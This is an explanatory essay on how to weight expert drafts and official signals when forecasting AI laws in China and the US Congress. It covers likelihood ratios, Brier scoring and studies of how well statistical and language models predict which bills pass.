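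Hangzhou's development and reform commission has drafted a regulation to promote the AI industry. 每日商报's *首次将“开源开放”设为独立章节* (2026) reports that the draft devotes a full chapter to open source and plans to moderately widen the fair use of copyrighted training data. A city cannot change national copyright law, so the fair use provision is more a policy preference than law. It suggests that the March 2024 draft's generous rule on training data has supporters in government, at least in a city with many AI companies.

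The Zhejiang team studied this regulation while writing its own draft, so similarities between the two are weak evidence of what Beijing will do. Scholars interviewed for Caixin's *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉 如何为AI划定法律边界* (2026) thought the Zhejiang draft responded to companies' complaints about duplicate compliance work and too many approvals. Ministry officials will hear the same complaints whether or not they read the draft.

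### An earlier contest between rival drafts

China's Civil Code also began with rival expert drafts. In the late 1990s the legislature enlisted a group of scholars to prepare a code. Two of them, Liang Huixing of CASS and Wang Liming of Renmin University, later led teams that each published a complete draft. They disagreed about where to put personality rights, such as the rights to one's name, likeness, reputation and privacy. Wang wanted a separate book of the code for them, while Liang thought they belonged with the general rules on persons because they are part of being a person and not something that people acquire or trade.

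The code that passed in May 2020 has a separate book on personality rights, as Wang wanted. Comparing the two drafts in the early 2000s would have shown that the question was open, but not how it would be settled. The official draft of December 2002 was a better guide because it already had such a book, but it did not indicate when the code would pass. The Standing Committee reviewed that draft once, separate laws on property and other subjects followed, and the full code took more than 17 years.

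Liang's and Wang's drafts also both had a book of general rules on obligations (the debts and duties that one person owes another), as in the German tradition that both men knew well. The 2002 official draft had no such book, and neither does the code. On this point, the official draft was a better guide to the code than the agreement between two rivals who shared a legal education.

The dispute over a National AI Office looks much like the one over personality rights. The CASS draft would create a new agency, while the March 2024 draft would leave the work to existing ministries, as the PIPL did. An official draft would probably settle the question immediately, even if the law took years.

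## How to weight an expert draft in a forecast of AI rules

A forecaster estimating the probability that China's AI law will create a National AI Office can start with how earlier expert drafts fared. The table lists nine cases.

| Expert text | Who wrote it, and for whom | Stage | What followed | What survived | What it added to the baseline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese privacy draft, 2005 | CASS team, for a State Council office | Before any bill | Law after 16 years | Little beyond common principles | Almost nothing |
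| Chinese privacy draft, 2019 | Renmin University project, no mandate | A year into official drafting | Law after 22 months | 40% to 66% of articles | 2 to 4 of the law's 74 articles |
| Two US e-commerce acts, 1999 | Uniform Law Commission, a standing body | Before most states acted | One enacted almost everywhere, the other in two states | Probably most of the text, where enacted | Not measured |
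| Model Penal Code, 1962 | American Law Institute, own initiative | Before most states' reforms | 34 new state codes by 1983 | General principles; culpability levels in about half the states | The culpability levels |
| US personal data act, 2021 | Uniform Law Commission | After three states had passed other models | No enactments | Nothing | Nothing |
| EU ethics guidelines, 2019 | Expert group, for the Commission | Before the proposal | AI Act after five years | Three of seven requirements almost in full, three in part | Little |
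| EU code of practice, 2024–25 | Thirteen experts, for the AI Office | After the Act | Final code after eight months | All 22 measures, at least in part | The list of mandatory risks |
| California report, 2025 | Academics, for the governor | After a veto, beside a new bill | Law after three months | Five of eight recommendations, in some form | How light the duties would be |
| Chinese AI drafts, 2023–26 | Three teams, no known mandate | After the State Council had listed a law | Nothing yet | Unknown | Unknown |

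When a law followed an expert draft, the draft was usually a better guide to the law's subjects than to its date or strictness. The California report was a better guide to strictness, probably because the governor had chosen the people who wrote it. Three of the four commissioned texts led to a law or a final code within little more than five years. The fourth, the 2005 Chinese draft, lost its sponsor when a restructuring moved the work elsewhere, so a commission should count for much less in a forecast once the office that gave it no longer handles the subject.

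The cases also differ in ways that no single rule covers. No government commissioned the Model Penal Code, yet it led to more new law than any of the commissioned texts. The Uniform Law Commission has over a century of experience, but no state enacted its 2021 act because states already had other states' laws to copy.

Seven of the nine cases in the table led to some law or final code. Even if the nine were a random sample of all expert drafts, that result would fit a true success rate anywhere from about 40% to 97%. They are not a random sample, and some are related. Two rows concern the same Chinese law and two the same American commission, so there are fewer than nine independent cases. Readers can use the table to decide what to ask about a new draft, but not to estimate its percentage chance of success.

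### Seven steps

1. Classify the draft by who asked for it, when it appeared and who controls the next version.
2. Set a base rate for whether and when a law will pass, without using the draft.
3. Write down the baseline for the law's content.
4. Estimate each provision separately, as a probability that assumes a law passes.
5. Count drafts with the same authors or sources once.
6. Update when an official text or plan appears.
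7. Write a question that a stranger could resolve, and score the forecast afterwards.

The base rate of enactment depends heavily on the legislature. *How Predictable is Your State?* (Eidelman, Kornilova and Argyle, 2018) reports that US states enact over 30% of bills on average. *Predicting and Understanding Law-Making with Word Vectors and an Ensemble Model* (Nay, 2016) reports that Congress enacted 2,513 of nearly 70,000 bills between 2001 and 2015, or under 4%. The same text would therefore start with about eight times the probability of enactment in an average state as in Congress. For China, the state's legislative plans are a better starting point than any count of bills, though about half of the planned laws under Hu Jintao missed their deadlines.

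A yearly rate can be used to forecast a longer period. If a state without a privacy law has a 10% chance of passing one each year, its chance over three years is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%. This assumes the rate holds steady, but no state passed a privacy law in 2025.

The baseline forecast for the content of China's AI law should start from existing regulations. Sheehan pointed out in 2023 that the CAC's rules on recommendation algorithms, deep synthesis and generative AI all required developers to file with the algorithm registry and assess their own security. He expected these reusable tools to make each later regulation easier to write. A filing duty is therefore a good guess for the AI law, even if no scholar proposes one.

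The same goes for impact assessments and the appointment of responsible staff. In DigiChina's forum, the lawyer Hunter Dorwart listed both among the overlaps between the CASS draft and data protection law.

Estimating each provision separately keeps the estimate for one from influencing the next. A provision deserves a higher estimate if existing law has something similar or if it leaves the hard choices to later rules. It deserves a lower one if it sets exact numbers, needs a new agency, or requires companies to do something they say is impossible.

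### Will China create a new AI regulator?

Likelihood ratios show how far a piece of evidence should move a forecast. A likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. The rule for using it is:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it does not, so a probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. "Prior" means before the evidence and "posterior" means after it.

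Suppose we want to forecast whether the first official draft of China's AI law will create a new national AI regulator. We start with a prior of 10%, a number invented for this example, because the PIPL left coordination to the CAC even though scholars wanted a new privacy agency. The prior should not be zero, because China did form a new data bureau in 2023. Sheehan also thought the CAC's lead might weaken as regulation moved beyond online content, though an existing ministry could take over without any new body.

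| Evidence | Chance of seeing it if a new regulator is planned | Chance of seeing it if not | Likelihood ratio | Probability afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clause in an expert draft | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 14% |
| Clause in an official State Council text | 90% | 5% | 18 | 67% |

For the expert draft, multiplying odds of 1 to 9 by 1.5 gives 1 to 6, a probability of one in seven. For the State Council text, multiplying the same odds by 18 gives 2 to 1, a probability of two in three.

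The third column matters most. Scholars often propose a new regulator whatever officials are planning, so their drafts would include the clause fairly often even if no new body were coming. The State Council would rarely publish such a clause unless it planned to create one.

A draft without the clause lowers the forecast. On the same figures, an expert draft would omit the clause 40% of the time if a regulator were planned and 60% of the time if not, a ratio of 0.67. The CASS draft proposes a National AI Office, while the March 2024 draft leaves the work to existing ministries. Their ratios, 1.5 and 0.67, multiply to 1, so the two drafts cancel out and the forecast returns to 10%.

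The CASS team has published three versions of its draft, but the later ones add almost no evidence because the same people will usually repeat their own proposal. If all three contained the clause and a forecaster treated them as independent, the ratio would be 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5, or about 3.4, and the forecast would rise to 27%, when 14% is closer to right. Once an official text appears, the forecaster should mostly stop counting the expert draft, because the official text already contains nearly everything the draft could reveal. Multiplying both ratios together would give 75%, which is too high.

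Official signals can be useful long before an official draft exists. In December 2020 the Chinese Communist Party's Central Committee published an outline on building a law-based society, which Sheehan identifies as the first party document to call specifically for measures on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. The CAC published draft rules on recommendation algorithms less than nine months later, and on deep synthesis less than fourteen months later. This is one favourable example, but no scholars' draft in the table gave as clear an indication of timing.

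The next table gives suggested weights for unusual clauses, meaning those the baseline would not predict. The ratios are judgements based on the nine cases and the official drafts that followed, and another forecaster could reasonably halve or double them.

| Kind of text | Evidence on whether and when | Likelihood ratio for an unusual clause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scholars' draft without a mandate | Almost none | 1 to 2 |
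| Draft for an office that still runs the project | Some | 2 to 4 |
| Draft by experts who control the final text | Strong, if they have a deadline | About 10 |
| Official draft of a law | Strong after a first reading | 10 to 20 |

### Dates, resolution and scoring

For a law to be in force by a certain date, lawmakers must adopt it and it must take effect by then, so a forecast should estimate both chances. Suppose, again with invented figures, that there is a 40% chance that lawmakers adopt the AI law by the end of 2028, and a 60% chance that a law adopted by then also takes effect by then. The chance that it is in force by the end of 2028 is 0.4 × 0.6 = 24%. A forecaster who skipped the second step would give 40%. Colorado repealed its AI act before it took effect, and the EU postponed its high-risk rules days before they were due to apply, so the chance that an adopted law takes effect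 on time should rarely be put close to 100%.

A question also needs wording that leaves little room for dispute. "Will China get an AI regulator?" could refer to a ministry, a committee or a new office inside the CAC. A better version would be "Will the first draft AI law published by the State Council or the Standing Committee establish a national body, outside any existing ministry or agency, whose main task is to regulate AI?" The question should have a closing date and be void if no draft appears by then, because counting it as "no" would mix a forecast of timing into a forecast of content. The Chinese text should decide the answer, since translations of drafts have contained serious mistakes.

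The Brier score measures how good a probability forecast was. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

Lower scores are better. A forecast of a 14% chance that the official draft contains a new regulator scores 0.02 if it doesn't and 0.74 if it does. A forecast of 67% scores 0.45 if it doesn't and 0.11 if it does. Always forecasting 50% scores 0.25 whatever the outcome.

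A single score shows very little, because a provision sensibly given a 14% chance of becoming law will still pass about one time in seven. Averaging the scores for 20 or 30 provisions is more useful. The forecaster can also record probabilities before and after reading the expert draft. If the second set has a lower average score, the draft improved the forecast by the difference.

### Three federal bills on frontier AI

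The procedure can be tested on pending proposals in the US Congress. In early December 2026 there were three serious proposals to regulate the most advanced models, and *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Representative Lori Trahan published a summary of her revised FRONTIER Act on 19 November, with the full text to follow, according to her press release on Targeted News Service. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Don Beyer and Celeste Maloy. Maloy is the only Republican backing any of the three.

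| Subject | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Regulator | New body in the Commerce Department | Same | Same |
| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside companies |
| Release | Government can block dangerous models | Approval required first | Commerce Secretary can block models |
| Binding federal safety standards | None | Licensing system | Yes, including possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |
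| Stronger state laws | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force |

Sitting legislators wrote these texts, but that alone is weak evidence that they will become law. *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) scanned the records of 82,967 federal bills from 2015 onwards and found 558 with titles about AI, of which 14 (2.5%) became law. The true rate is a little higher because some of those bills are still pending, and the count misses AI provisions inside larger bills. The few that pass are often narrow. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's selective list, showed only one enacted law as of January, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which targets intimate images published without consent.

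Committee approval has not been enough either. None of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee in summer 2026 had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

Time is the biggest obstacle for the three current texts, because bills that have not passed will lapse when the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027. The chance that any of them becomes law in the present Congress is probably well below 1%. It is more useful to forecast whether a federal law with binding safety duties for frontier developers will be signed by the end of 2028.

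Several signals support a higher estimate. Democrats will control both chambers, and AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026) contrasts their plans with the outgoing Congress's decision not to restrict AI. In November, Senate Democrats were debating how to set guardrails quickly, according to the Associated Press's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026). Chris Van Hollen, who is running for majority leader, backs mandatory independent evaluation and liability for developers, according to Giella's *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader* (2026). But these signals all come from one party after one election, so they should count as roughly one piece of evidence.

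However, President Trump still opposed regulation in September, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), and Congress needs two thirds of both chambers to override a veto. Yet Hashim and colleagues report that a White House task force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. An estimate of about 15% seems reasonable, though another forecaster could defend half or double that. It is well above the rate for a single bill because any of several bills could pass.

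State laws are part of the baseline for forecasting what a rule will contain. California and New York already require published safety frameworks and incident reports. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares both laws with the Great American AI Act, the broader draft from which Representative Jay Obernolte and his colleagues took the FRONTIER Act. The broader draft covered only developers with more than $50 million in revenue and counted some incidents as critical even if nobody was harmed.

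The baseline should also include executive practice. The Center for American Progress reports that OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and that the administration cleared a broad launch in July 2026. The MONITOR Act's licensing system would make that practice a legal requirement, so it is a smaller change than it appears.

The three proposals appeared within weeks of one another and address the same recent incidents, so they are not three independent pieces of evidence for a Commerce Department regulator. The successive versions of the FRONTIER Act certainly count only once, but they show that the clause overriding state laws is the least stable. A June draft by Obernolte and Trahan would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The July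 version, which Obernolte sponsored and Trahan co-sponsored, limited the override to three functions, according to the commentary *Congress moves at tech pace*. Trahan's November revision leaves stronger state laws in force, and Obernolte has not formally joined it.

The next table gives rough estimates for four provisions. The last column multiplies the middle one by 15%.

| Provision | Main evidence | Chance if a law passes | Chance by the end of 2028 |
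| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Incident reports to government | Both state laws, and earlier federal texts | 85% | 13% |
| Outside testing or audits | All three proposals and the White House deadline, but governors rejected audits | 65% | 10% |
| Override of some state laws | Republicans wanted it in July, and the president can veto | 50% | 8% |
| Approval before every release | Only the MONITOR Act, though close to current practice | 20% | 3% |

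The third row differs from all three current proposals. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) quotes Jacobs calling the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states, and Maloy also wants to leave them room. But agreement among bills that cannot yet pass is weak evidence about the one that does, because a text that has to win over more Republicans and the president may well look more like the July version.

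### What statistical and language models can predict

In 2012 Yano, Smith and Wilkerson studied which bills in Congress survive committee, and according to Nay they found that a bill's text helps predict this. Nay took on the harder task of predicting which bills become law. He trained models on earlier Congresses, tested them on the next one, and repeated this seven times for 68,863 bills in all. The models used the words of the bill, its context (such as whether the sponsor belonged to the majority party), or both.

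| Nay's forecasts, average Brier score | Using the bill as introduced | Using its latest version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base rate only | 0.035 | 0.035 |
| Text only | 0.035 | 0.027 |
| Context only | 0.031 | 0.028 |
| Text and context | 0.029 | 0.021 |

These scores look excellent only because enactment is rare. If 3.65% of bills pass, always forecasting 3.65% gives an average score of 0.0365 × 0.9635, or 0.035, which matches the base rate's score. The best model at introduction cut that score by about 17%, and the best model with later information cut it by 40%.

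On this measure, the text of a newly introduced bill predicted no better than the base rate. An expert draft, which has no sponsor yet, is unlikely to do better. A bill's text became informative later, partly because Congress rewrites the bills it intends to pass. For 87% of bills, the latest version was still the original because the bill had gone no further.

Studies outside Congress had similar results. Eidelman and colleagues used the text of more than a million state bills to predict which would receive floor action. Combining the text with facts about the legislature and its members worked best, improving accuracy by 18% on average over each state's baseline. *Predicting and Analyzing Law-Making in Kenya* (Babafemi and Akinfaderin, 2020) found that a bill's wording mattered less than its category and when it was introduced.

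Language models' accuracy scores have made predicting legislation look easier than it is. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4o short descriptions of 10,000 bills from 1973 to 2016 and asked whether each had passed. It was right 91.2% of the time for the House and 92.5% for the Senate. But only 7.4% of the bills had passed the House and 6.0% the Senate, so answering "no" every time would have been right 92.6% and 94.0% of the time.

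GPT-4o's training data also included many of the bills. Given the first half of a bill's description, the model reproduced the rest word for word for 344 bills. It still did so for 330 when told to ignore anything after the bill's introduction. A fair test needs a model whose training ended before the bills existed, or forecasts recorded before the outcome.

Le and colleagues tested language models on 99 AI bills from several jurisdictions, 38 of which had passed. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on bills that passed and bills that failed, so always answering "no" scores 0.50. A rule based only on whether a bill was federal scored 0.86. A model that read the bill's text scored 0.80, and adding dated events from before the decision raised this to 0.89. A system of several cooperating models reached 0.96, but 64% of the bills predated its models' training, so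 the training data may have included their results.

The same researchers tested predictions about whom a policy would help or harm. A small model trained on past cases did better than much larger models given only instructions, and having simulated stakeholders debate did not reliably improve the predictions. This task is closer to forecasting a law's content, but it starts from a finished text and does not show which clauses would survive. Both studies used models well behind those of late 2026, so their scores probably understate what current systems can do. Newer models are also harder to test fairly on old bills, because their training data includes more of the outcomes.

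### Common errors

- Treating a detailed draft as a likely one. Detail makes a proposal easier to imagine but less likely to pass intact. If a clause has ten independent details, each with an 80% chance of surviving, the chance that all ten survive is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. The most detailed chapters of the 2019 Chinese privacy draft were the ones lawmakers mostly dropped.
- Confusing a bill with its number. Nay points out that H.R. 3590 began as a short bill on housing tax rules for service members and became the 906-page Affordable Care Act. A forecast that H.R. 3590 would pass would have been right and useless.
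- Forecasting 0% or 100%. The Brier score punishes a confident error with a 1, but the logarithmic score, another common measure, makes it infinite. This happened to one of Nay's models, which read only the titles of bills.
- Ignoring what did not happen. A legislative plan that drops a law, or a year without an official draft, should lower a forecast even though there is no new document to read.
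- Moving too far on the latest text. A new scholars' draft gets press coverage for a week, but on the figures in the regulator example it should move a forecast by only about four percentage points.
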